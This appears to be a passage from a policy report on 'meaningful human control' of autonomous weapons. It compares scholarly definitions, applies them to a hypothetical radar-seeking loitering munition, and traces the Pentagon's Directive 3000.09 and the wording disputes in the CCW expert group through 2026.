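- **Level 3:** a program selects a target and a person must approve it.
- **Level 4:** a program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can override it.
- **Level 5:** a program selects and attacks on the basis of the mission set at activation, with no further human involvement.

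Levels 1 and 2 would be the default, but states could agree on exceptions, written as "if-then" rules about what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. If a system only shoots down incoming rockets, as Israel's Iron Dome does, level 4 may be enough. If planners have already picked the target, level 3 may be enough, since the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. An ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm always counts in favour of more human control, because it makes the weapon harder to predict.

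The levels describe who does what, so they have the same problem as the "loop" labels. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognize this and also require training and systems that can explain their suggestions, but they concede that the more advanced learning systems could not yet provide such explanations. Their plan also depends on states agreeing on each exception, which the CCW's consensus rule makes hard.

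Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tried to merge the competing lists. He collected statements from governments, organisations and scholars published between 2013 and 2021 and arranged their common elements in the order a commander would encounter them. The commander first becomes aware of the weapon, the surroundings and how the two will interact. The commander then decides whether to use the weapon at all, a step called "weaponeering" that Kwik considers the most powerful form of control. After that, the commander can limit the targets, the area and the time, or keep a live link to the weapon. Kwik treats predictability and accountability as results of carrying out the other elements properly.

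Kwik's most useful idea is that the parts of his scheme can compensate for each other. For example, a commander who does not fully understand a weapon can restrict it more tightly. Kwik also believes that the scheme closes the accountability gap, because a commander who knew the risks and recklessly launched anyway has plainly caused the violation. This only partly answers Crootof's objection, since her hard case is a commander who was careful but unlucky. Even a reckless commander might escape prosecution, because Roff and Moyes report an argument that international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness in combat.

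Kwik built on what his sources shared, so he had to leave out what divided them. Some hold that a person must be able to intervene while the weapon is in flight, while others firmly deny it. He includes the live link needed to intervene, but warns that opinions differ. In a published report otherwise full of praise, a peer reviewer of *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* remarked that Kwik was very reluctant to take sides on the few real controversies, and suspected that he underestimated how opaque AI can be.

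### An invented attack on a radar

The differences are easier to see in a single hypothetical case. A commander approves the launch of a loitering munition that homes in on radar signals. It will search a 20 km by 20 km square for up to two hours and dive onto the source of the first signal that matches its list of enemy air-defence radars. Yesterday's reconnaissance found several such radars in the square, along with some villages. The commander does not know which radar the munition will hit. The army has tested the weapon and trained the crew, but after launch the crew cannot see what the munition is approaching or call it back.

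None of the writers has judged this case, so the verdicts below are applications of their conditions.

| Account | Verdict on these facts | Missing fact that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Not met, because the commander knows too little to judge whether the strike is lawful | A fresh survey showing that only air-defence radars match the signal and that none is near civilians |
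| Roff and Moyes | Probably not met, because old information has to cover 400 square km for two hours | Whether the search is aimed at one known battery, so that it is plausibly a single attack |
| Crootof | Undecided | The civilian harm to expect from this munition and from the alternatives |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracing probably met, tracking not | Whether the munition or its crew would react if a radar moved next to a hospital |
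| Ekelhof | Undecided, because the commander is only one part of the process | What lawyers, planners and intelligence staff checked before the launch |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Not met, because this is level 5 on an offensive mission | An exception agreed between states |
| Kwik | Not met, because awareness is weak and the limits are loose | The same fresh survey, or much tighter limits |

Most of these writers do not see the commander's ignorance of which radar will be attacked as the decisive flaw. Horowitz and Scharre could accept it if every possible target were lawful to attack. Only Amoroso and Tamburrini object to it more or less directly, because they think a person should choose the target.

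Cutting the search from two hours to ten minutes would help less than it seems to, because a lorry carrying a radar at 60 km an hour could still travel ten kilometres in that time, halfway across the square. Kwik, like Roff and Moyes, would be somewhat better satisfied, since less can change during the flight. But the reconnaissance would already be a day old at launch, so the verdict under Horowitz and Scharre would not change.

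Shrinking the area has a bigger effect, provided that somebody has looked at it, because four square kilometres of a town can contain far more people than four hundred of steppe. Suppose the commander keeps the ten-minute limit and draws a square of 2 km by 2 km, with no houses in it, around a battery that a drone photographed a few minutes ago. This meets the conditions of Horowitz and Scharre and those of Kwik. The operation looks like one attack, which should satisfy Roff and Moyes if the commander is at the tactical level. The tracking condition is arguably met too. The munition would still ignore a hospital, but the humans and the machine together did respond to the relevant reasons, because the planners would have drawn the square elsewhere if it had contained a hospital. Amoroso and Tamburrini are the hardest to satisfy. They later allowed that such a weapon might be acceptable if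 the space and time were so narrow that its choices could reliably be traced to a person, but they treated a missile that searches for targets inside a box drawn by its operator as a borderline case and decided against it.

Another version of the example keeps the original square and two hours but adds a recall button. The button changes almost nothing unless the crew has a live picture, because otherwise they have no reason to press it. If the picture is clear and the dive is slow enough, an operator who notices an ambulance beside the radar can stop the attack, which tracking alone did not allow. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, the munition moves from level 5 to level 4 but still fails, because they accept level 4 only for purely defensive weapons. Crootof would welcome the recall option if it reduced the expected harm, but would oppose requiring it if that forced the army to use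 a cruder weapon instead. A live link can also break. Zamani mentions Russia's Uran-9 combat robot, whose remote control frequently malfunctioned in Syria.

### Where the accounts meet and where they part

All of these writers want someone to know what the weapon is likely to do, and nearly all want limits on its effects and a person who can answer for those effects. Crootof is the partial exception on accountability, because she doubts that human control will mean there is someone a court could convict.

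They disagree mainly about when control has to happen. ICRAC wanted it at the moment of attack. *Meaningful human command* (2023) considers whether commanders can exercise it in advance, through "advance control directives" prepared before deployment. Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* urges experts to trace the human judgment embedded in a weapon over its whole life cycle. How much people can safely decide in advance depends on how much can change between launch and impact. Very little may change for a submarine hunting warships in an empty ocean, but almost everything could change for the munition in the original square, which is why the commander's fresh photograph mattered more than the recall button.

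Writers also disagree about what control is. Horowitz and Scharre place it largely in the operator's knowledge, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven in how the humans and machines behave together, and Ekelhof in the organisation. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes it as an "emergent property" of people and machines working as a team, and says that several people may exercise it at different moments. Zamani argues that meaningful human control works better as a framework for reviewing and governing weapons than as a test for soldiers to apply in battle.

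This disagreement affects what would count as proof of control. An inspector checking whether an army controls its radar-seeking munitions could question the commander about the target area, put a mock hospital next to a test radar, or read the headquarters' approval files. An army could do well in any one of these inspections and badly in the other two.

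## What do governments mean by human control?

The United States adopted its own standard five months before Article 36 published its first paper on meaningful human control. In November 2012 the Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, an internal policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

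One concern of the 2012 policy was "unintended engagements". In a passage that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, the policy defined these as force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The causes it covered included jamming, decoys and enemy infiltration of the supply chain.

The department revised the directive in January 2023. An official expected AI to play a growing part in a range of systems, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The text grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and a new working group, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The department kept the sentence about human judgment, and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it had missed a chance to clear up the sentence's ambiguity. The glossary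 supports this criticism, since it defines "operator" and "fielding" but not "appropriate" or "judgment".

The standard requires weapons to be designed so that the people who plan and launch attacks can exercise judgment, but it does not require anyone to approve each target.

### What the Pentagon checks

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) sets out a review by senior officials, and what "appropriate" means in practice depends on that review. Two definitions determine which weapons need it. A weapon that selects and engages its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not.

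The same munition can count as autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how an army intends to use it. The hypothetical radar-seeking munition would be autonomous when searching 400 square kilometres for anything on its list, because the commander chose types of radar rather than a particular one. It might count as semi-autonomous if the commander sent it into a small square around one photographed battery, because the definition of semi-autonomous includes homing munitions whose users rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen targets.

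The U.S. Department of Defense directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. Supervised weapons, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, are also exempt if they defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at objects, not people. So are supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, and some non-lethal weapons. The directive does not cover mines, or software that is not part of a weapon system, so its safeguards do not apply when an officer approves targets from a list produced by such software.

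Other autonomous weapons need approval from three officials before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These officials verify that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check the testing plans and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, it must pass a second review, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. This time the officials look for evidence that the finished weapon works under realistic conditions, that engineers can reprogram it quickly, and that trained operators can understand it and switch it off. The deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

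One of the checks addresses Roff and Moyes's worry that a single order could cover too much. The weapon must finish its attacks within a time and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and otherwise stop or request more input. But the directive sets no maximum time or area. If a commander intends a two-hour search of a large square, a weapon that carries it out passes this check, and only the lawyers, or officials who judged the search inappropriate, could prevent it.

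### Why "judgment"?

The American delegation gave its clearest explanation in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE. It wrote that the directive's wording reflected "a deliberate decision to permit weapons that are programmed to make 'decisions'" about targeting. It added that the machine itself did not need to be able to assess whether a target was a military objective, because people could ensure lawful use in other ways.

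On this view, a person judges before launch that using the weapon in those circumstances will be lawful, and the weapon must then do what that person expected. The word "control" suggests that a person operates the weapon directly, which may be neither possible nor helpful. The United States (2019) argued that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties. If so, a legal duty to keep control could rule out the weapon that would do less harm, as Crootof also feared.

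"Judgment" is a weak term because a commander's judgment can stop at launch. A commander may think hard before launching a munition, learn a minute later that a school bus has entered the area, and be unable to do anything about it. The directive partly makes up for this with its rules on limits and on switching systems off, which are rules about control even if the department doesn't call them that.

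### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, which his administration calls the Department of War, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims more generally to speed up the use of AI by removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline was 3 September, one day before states in Geneva adopted their text on "control and human judgment". It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or whether the directive still contains the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

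The memorandum does not contain that phrase, so it neither protects it nor orders its removal. It does address control, requiring the AI that American forces adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action as needed. This is close to the idea of a human on the loop, and it applies to military AI in general.

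In a letter to the defense secretary a week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect people if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Most of his questions concerned American interests. He warned that autonomous weapons might hit American troops and that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded one into harming civilians so that an ally would close its bases to the United States. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July, argued that the definitions needed only an update.

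An unpublished targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, was further evidence that the Pentagon's thinking was changing. Bloomberg reporters had seen the doctrine, and their account appeared in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes humans initiating actions in current practice, and it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", and that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

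A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Taken literally, this is stricter than the directive, which has permitted autonomous weapons since 2012, but the official may have meant only the AI programs now in use. On the same day, the department's chief AI officer promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", so the department was still using the old vocabulary, at least in public statements.

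### Nine positions on four questions

Other governments had to explain what they meant by human control when the GGE met online on 28 May 2025. By then the rolling text, the chair's draft of an instrument, contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether people can exercise control more indirectly, for instance beforehand. He also asked which circumstances should affect the answer. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025), written for Reaching Critical Will, gives the fullest account of the replies, but it is not exhaustive and includes nothing from China.

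Australia, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Germany, Ireland, Britain and the ICRC supported the chair's phrase, though Austria and Belgium would have preferred it to include "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. But a government's support for the phrase doesn't reliably show what it wanted. Britain and Australia had also sponsored draft articles based on IHL with the United States and eight other states that year, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Eleven European states, including Germany and France, submitted a separate paper on the "human element", and no state sponsored both.

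Four questions distinguish governments' positions more clearly than the phrase "human control" does. The table draws on the May consultation and uses the directive and earlier statements to fill some gaps.

| Position | Does the law already require control? | When must people exercise it? | What is it control of? | Who decides whether it is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No, it is one way of complying with IHL | Before or during the attack, depending on the weapon | The decision to use force, under the name "judgment" | Its own senior officials, for its own weapons |
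| Russia | No | Before or during | Mainly the limits of the mission | Each state |
| Britain | No, but compliance with IHL depends on it | Throughout the weapon's life | Its effects, with judgment covering the decision | Not recorded |
| Australia | No, it is a means of complying | Not necessarily during the attack | Its effects, with judgment covering the decision | Not recorded |
| Austria | Existing rules come close, but states need a new concept | In development and during the attack | The use of force | States together, perhaps with an annex of good practice |
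| Mexico | Existing rules are hard to apply, so states need new ones | Before and during | The weapon and its effects, with judgment covering the decision | States together, through specific rules |
| South Africa | Not recorded | Throughout targeting | The operation of the weapon, with judgment covering permission to use it | Not recorded |
| ICRC | Partly, and states need new binding rules | Not directly at all times | The weapon's effects | States together, through prohibitions and restrictions |
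| Human Rights Watch | States need a new treaty | At the time of attack | The decision on each attack | States together, through a treaty |

### A duty, or a way of doing one's duty?

The American delegation denied that any treaty or customary rule requires "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Its best argument was that states already understood human control in different ways, and that treating the phrase as a single standard would give them still more room to differ. It wanted the GGE to spell out the existing legal rules and then the specific measures that put them into practice.

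Two armies could promise context-appropriate control over the same munition, yet one might let it search for targets for ten minutes and the other for ten hours. Each could say that its choice suits the context. If the rule instead set a maximum search time, it would at least be clear which army had broken it.

Britain and Australia both accepted that IHL contains no separate requirement of human control, and Australia backed the chair's wording only as a compromise. Britain nevertheless called control essential, because a person must be able to make informed judgments about a weapon and control its effects to obey existing rules. In practice, Britain's position differs little from that of the United States. Both want measures that secure compliance. The difference is that Britain is willing to call these measures collectively "human control".

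Austria went further and argued that the phrase stays close to existing law. It pointed to Article 57(2) of Additional Protocol I, which among other things requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. This is hard to do without control over the attack. The United States replied that the duty had not produced a rule requiring control. That may be correct, since the duty depends on what is feasible, and armies have long fired shells that could not be recalled.

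Austria's second argument, which does not depend on the first, is that states have a job to make new law for new problems, as they did with cluster munitions. The American reply about existing law does not answer this argument, because the lack of a rule is no reason not to write one. Mexico likewise preferred to agree on specific new rules rather than look for a common reading of the old ones. South Korea also wanted new rules, but it shared the American worry about vague terms and asked for at least a footnote or a single page explaining the phrase.

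Article 36 tried to meet the demand for detail by calling both "meaningful human control" and the chair's phrase an "overarching shorthand", whose content more specific obligations would have to supply. The United States rejected the word "shorthand", saying it would confuse matters, but like Article 36 it wanted the specific obligations written down. Both also objected that the chair's background paper had described weapons as applying distinction or proportionality, which only people can do.

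They still disagreed about whether states need a general duty in addition to the list. Such a duty would cover weapons that nobody thought of when drawing up the list, but it would also bring the uncertainty that the United States complained of. The Pentagon has accepted that uncertainty in its own rules, which put the undefined word "appropriate" at the head of their list of checks.

### Before the attack or during it

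Opponents agreed more about the timing of control than their speeches suggest. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said that the law does not always require direct control. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target. Russia rejected the chair's phrase but agreed that control can take other forms, such as limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use. France included much the same limits in a weapon's "operational framework". American officials check similar limits when they ask whether a weapon will stay within its intended time and area.

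France added that operators must be able to monitor the weapon's reliability during the mission and, in some situations, deactivate it when feasible. Russia also listed timely intervention and deactivation. The ICRC, which wants a treaty that Russia opposes, also saw no need for direct physical control at all times, as long as people keep control over the effects.

Human Rights Watch was the clearest dissenter. It wanted people to exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", because proportionality depends on expected civilian harm and military advantage, which can both change quickly. Limits set in advance may therefore rest on outdated facts. It made a similar point about "kill switches", which are useful only if operators have enough time to use them. The Interagency Institute, another observer, wanted operations to stay slow enough for people to follow.

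The governments that accept earlier control answer that the amount of control needed depends on the place. Ireland suggested that a system on the open sea might need less direct control than one in a city, and that people must make more of the judgments where civilians are hard to tell from fighters. Human Rights Watch replied that the level of control available should instead determine where an army may use the weapon. It also doubted that a weapon built for empty places would stay there, because weapons spread and people misuse them.

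That last worry is a reason to ban a weapon even when a particular use of it is harmless. The proportionality argument is narrower, and it is more an objection to relying on old information than to control before launch in itself.

Austria's position was in between. It said that control is always necessary, both in development and during the attack, but did not say that it must always be direct. It argued that indirect control differs from direct control in quality, not only in happening earlier. The Austrian and German views could describe the same weapon, even though they sound like opposites. If engineers limit a munition to a small area and the limit works throughout the flight, Germany could call this control before the attack and Austria could call it indirect control during the attack.

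### The weapon, its effects or the decision

Several delegations wanted to separate "judgment" from "control", but they drew the line in different places. South Africa used "control" to mean directly operating and engaging with the weapon, with human oversight throughout targeting. It used "judgment" to mean the higher-level decision about when, how and under what conditions to use the weapon. South Africa wanted both terms in the text so that the person who attacks a target and the person who authorised the weapon would each be accountable for their part.

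Australia also gave judgment to commanders, but its idea of control covered the measures that determine a weapon's effects, including design, testing and mission settings. An engineer who tests a seeker in a laboratory therefore helps control the weapon in the Australian sense, though hardly in the South African one. A ten-minute limit on a search is a control measure for Australia, while for South Africa it looks more like a condition of use, which belongs to judgment. Two delegates could therefore vote for "judgment and control" and disagree about which term covers the limit.

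Britain's definition was close to Australia's. Mexico saw judgment as the legal and ethical evaluation of a weapon, first in general and then in a given situation. It wanted control to include the power to step in when circumstances change or the algorithm shows a bias. Brazil called judgment and control different but interlinked. Germany was reluctant to separate them, since people exercise judgment when they control algorithms and operations.

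The strongest argument for focusing on effects, as the ICRC does, is that victims suffer them whatever the operator was doing at the time. This approach also produces a usable rule against unpredictable weapons, because nobody can control the effects of a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that, after the November 2026 review conference, the ICRC again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. But control of effects would not satisfy someone who objects to a machine choosing which soldier dies, even if it always chooses lawfully. The ICRC addresses that objection separately by calling for a ban on systems that directly target people.

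How much a government promises also depends on which weapons the promise covers. The rolling text described autonomous weapons as able to "select and engage" a target without human intervention. Israel, Singapore, South Korea and the United States wanted to add "identify". The United States explained that an old-fashioned contact mine explodes when something touches it, without identifying anything, and that mines already have their own rules. Austria objected that only one of the five loitering munitions in the chair's background paper would then count as autonomous. The ICRC feared that the change would exclude the crudest devices, which are likely to be the least discriminating. It considered identification and selection normally one process and preferred a single word for both.

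The American directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets, without using the word "identify", and excludes mines in a separate clause. A similar clause would be a simpler way to exclude mines from an international text, and the definition would still cover the other four munitions.

### Who decides whether control is enough?

Russia gave the plainest answer, that states should keep discretion over the forms and methods of control. A serious reason for this is that only the army that owns a weapon knows its software, its test results and the plan of attack, and it will not show these to a rival. But Russia had also objected that the chair's phrase was subjective and open to different interpretations, and its own position gives states at least as much freedom to interpret.

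Russia and the United States opposed the phrase together, but their positions differed. The United States criticised any approach whose application "varies depending on the state and its policies" and said it wanted a unified understanding of the law.

For American weapons, however, the three reviewing officials apply the standard themselves, and they work for the department that wants the weapon. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2023 that the directive also allows sales abroad, after which the United States no longer has exclusive control of the weapon. The buyer's judgment then replaces that of the American officials.

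Austria, Mexico and Article 36 wanted states to agree on more of the standard together, either as specific rules or, as Austria suggested, in an annex of good practice. Critics could then check an army's conduct against a shared text. But nobody in Varella's account proposed an outside body to check compliance, so even with a detailed common text, each government would still be the first to decide whether its own weapons met the standard.

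In April 2018 Human Rights Watch (2018) told the GGE that virtually all states wanted to maintain human control over the use of force, and that "control", "judgment" and "intervention" were different terms for this one concept. Seven years later the United States concluded that states did not mean the same thing by a similar set of terms. The answers of May 2025 mostly support Human Rights Watch on timing, since France, Russia and the ICRC all accept control that is not direct. They support the United States on who decides, because Russia demands discretion while Austria demands a common standard, and no choice of word would reconcile the two.

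## What happened when UN experts had to agree on the words?

From 2024 to 2026 the GGE tried to write a text that Austria, Russia, the United States and every other party to the CCW could accept. It met formally for thirty days, and between sessions its chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated successive drafts. Most of the delegates' remarks on these drafts are quoted from transcripts that the UN makes by speech recognition. The transcripts are not official records and contain obvious errors, so a quotation from them may be off by a word.

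### From responsibility to control

The CCW's parties had endorsed a simpler formula in 2019 as part of a set of guiding principles. According to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), they agreed that "human responsibility" for decisions on using weapons and force "must be retained".

Someone can be responsible for an attack without controlling it. A navy can hold a captain responsible for everything a munition does after launch, even if the captain had no way to affect it. The UN experts seem to have been unable to agree on control in 2019. In *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, an undated account apparently of that year's session, Reaching Critical Will complains that the two countries objected to references to human control. The talks ran until three in the morning and produced a document that Reaching Critical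 Will called "minimalistic".

Six years later the GGE had got much further, at least provisionally. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, declares that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. It then lists five measures by which states "should" ensure such control:

- They keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations.
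- They make sure that its users can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- They prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including by learning in the field.
- They can deactivate it in time, or they build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself.
- They confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

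Most of this list would be familiar to a reader of Kwik or of Roff and Moyes, but it contains no figures. The hypothetical munition that searches 400 square kilometres for two hours and one that searches four square kilometres for ten minutes are both limited in area and duration. Delegations had agreed on which limits matter but not on where to set them. Even that agreement was conditional, since the text also says that no part had reached consensus until the whole had.

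### A ban or a means of compliance

Article 36 had proposed in 2014 that a duty to keep human control should by itself prohibit weapons that lacked it. The December text separates its prohibitions from the need for human control. It prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. It also prohibits using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and attacking civilians with any autonomous weapon. None of these prohibitions mentions human control, which appears in a later paragraph as something states need in order to comply.

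Suppose a navy sends a radar-seeking munition over an empty stretch of ocean for two days, where only enemy warships transmit. The crew cannot see what the munition is doing, and it sinks a warship. Under a rule banning weapons without human control, a critic would only have to prove that nobody had control. Under the December wording, the navy could reply that it hit a lawful target, endangered no civilians and therefore complied with IHL. The critic would have to show that the navy could not foresee the effects or had taken poor precautions.

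The same sentence can also be read more strictly. If control is "needed" to ensure compliance, no army can be sure of complying without it, and the sentence is almost as strong as a ban. The verb "should" in the list of measures weakens that reading, as does the American position of May 2025 that no existing rule requires such control.

The prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects covers some of what a ban on uncontrolled weapons would have covered. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) singled it out as essential because it puts into practice the existing rules against indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The prohibition would not stop an army from using a predictable weapon that nobody supervises. The ICRC also still wanted a separate ban on weapons triggered by the presence of people.

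### Where the word "human" goes

In den Bosch revised the rolling text again on 5 June 2026 and put it into a draft report on 7 July. Paragraph 36 of that draft required human judgment and control. In Human Rights Watch's statement to the group's last session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty described the requirement's main parts: a responsible chain of command, operational limits, a rule that only a human may change the target and mission parameters, and the ability to switch the weapon off.

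By then the draft had dropped one of the December measures, which restricted these weapons to military objects. The ICRC wanted a version of this restriction back, limited to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. An army may lawfully attack the bus while it is carrying soldiers, but a weapon that hits it after it has returned to service will kill civilian passengers.

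In August, in den Bosch circulated further suggestions for the wording. On 1 September Human Rights Watch told the delegates that many of the suggestions merely fine-tuned the language, but it "strongly" recommended linking "human" to both "judgment" and "control". That week the delegates were discussing the phrase "control and human judgment", which reverses the order of the nouns.

A reader will normally take "human" to cover both nouns in "human judgment and control", but only "judgment" in "control and human judgment", so the second wording allows the control to come from something other than a person. One program might keep a munition inside its square, for example, and another might abort the dive if a camera recognised a red cross on a roof. Such devices are useful, and Roff and Moyes had been willing to count intervention by another system. But a government that relied on them alone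 could claim to have "control" through software and "human judgment" through the officer who ordered the launch.

According to the United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the earlier wording but could support the new one, "as the text clarifies that such control is exercised by humans". That reasoning holds as long as the clarification stays with the phrase. If a defence ministry copies only "control and human judgment" into its own policy, it adopts a weaker version that doesn't specify that humans exercise the control.

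The new word order also kept together the phrase "human judgment", which the United States has used since 2012. "Meaningful" had disappeared from the chair's wording much earlier. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event on 1 September whose title ends with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

### "Shall", "should" and the last two days

On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch presented a new draft. He had deleted the paragraph in the December version that said states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, apart from small numbers for training and countermeasures.

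According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, but that "should" might suggest states are free to ignore duties they already have. He had no solution and left the matter to possible future negotiations. The difficulty came from the GGE's mandate, which required the group to write elements of an instrument without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. India asked that afternoon for "the right modal verbs" for the same reason.

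Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia regretted the lack of any provision on transferring these weapons. In the afternoon, Cuba, Chile, New Zealand and the Philippines also objected to the deletion or regretted it, according to the United Nations transcript. Still, most speakers said they could live with the draft if nobody weakened it further. Switzerland called it "a minimum substantive basis" and warned that more deletions might jeopardize the whole package. Brazil called further dilution "untenable", and Norway spoke of a "razor-thin landing zone".

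More deletions followed, and the states that had given these warnings joined the consensus all the same. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text. It lists the following losses:

- references to design and development
- the reference to ethical considerations
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
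- the scope of the applicable law, which shrank from international law in general to IHL

On Thursday, Chile complained that explainability no longer appeared alongside the other three words. Those three were still in the draft that afternoon, when Peru praised them, so they must have been removed in the last day or so.

The four words matter because a commander's judgment depends on the weapon behaving as expected. In July the draft still required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, and the ICRC considered such requirements essential to meaningful human control. The opposing argument also had substance. In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the words as agreed terms of IHL and saw no shared interpretation of them. In another United Nations transcript, one delegate was willing to accept "predictable"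 and "explainable" but pointed out that they have separate technical meanings. The delegate considered it most important that a weapon be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment.

In the end the GGE kept a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is a lower standard than reliability, because an army can understand a weapon that is unreliable. It may know from careful tests, for example, that its munition dives onto the wrong radar one time in five.

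The removal of "design and development" is harder to assess. If a rule covers only the use of a weapon, it does not apply to an engineer who leaves out an abort function, and the commander who receives the weapon can do little about the omission. But the GGE did not remove the subject entirely. The adopted text still contains a paragraph on legal reviews, and in den Bosch told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that the text includes measures against risk "at various stages of the life cycle".

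The narrowing to IHL matters most outside ordinary combat. Human Rights Watch had welcomed the July wording, "applicable international law, in particular IHL", because it left room for human rights law, under which the police may use force only as a last resort. The ICRC feared that weapons designed to attack people would be used in law enforcement as well as in war.

According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted text kept three important parts: a description of the weapons, limits on systems that cannot comply with the law, and an affirmation that compliance requires human control and judgment. In den Bosch likewise told the preparatory meeting that the text requires control and human judgment and specifies how people exercise them, according to the United Nations transcript. On this point the adopted text is at least as firm as the December draft, which said that control was "needed" and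 that states "should" ensure it. The adopted text gives much less detail about what makes a weapon controllable.

### What the words apply to

The duty of control covers only weapons that fit the description in paragraph 25, so delegations disputed that paragraph too. In November 2024 the provisional text, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025), described a system that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. By December 2025 a system had to be able to identify, select *and* engage a target, and the adopted text keeps all three verbs. The United States had wanted this in May 2025. The ICRC had opposed it then, but called the July version "workable and principled" and asked states not to narrow it further.

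States also argued over the word "lethal". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, many delegations, including Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Sweden, considered it unnecessary. IHL does not distinguish between lethal and other weapons, and death is an effect of an attack rather than a property of the weapon. The December text kept the word but added that a weapon can still fit the description even if an army can use it without killing anyone. The adopted text moved loss of life into the main sentence. Paragraph 25 describes weapons and other components that together are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with fatal results and no action by an operator.

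Before the adoption, in den Bosch read several understandings into the record to limit the damage from loose wording. The United Nations transcript contains three that could decide real cases.

The first was that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. So a munition that could kill a radar's crew seems to count as lethal even when it hits an unattended radar. He also recorded that a system's purpose or main function makes no difference, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to the contrary. An army therefore cannot exempt a weapon by saying that it built it for reconnaissance.

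His third point concerned the phrase "specific group of targets" in the description. He took it to mean a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of target and the system selects which objects to attack, the weapon still fits the description. The Pentagon's directive makes almost the same distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

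That line fits badly with the first understanding. The hypothetical radar-seeking munition can search a wide area for any radar on its list, so it has the capability whatever its orders are. But if a commander sends it against one photographed battery, people have determined the group of targets, and the weapon would seem to be excluded. The exception therefore depends on the orders for each mission, even though the capability stays the same. In den Bosch asked delegates to read the sentences together and consistently, but a weapons lawyer still would not know which one takes precedence.

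Nobody challenged these understandings when he invited comments. Turkey was the only state to speak, and it began by saying that it would not discuss paragraph 25.

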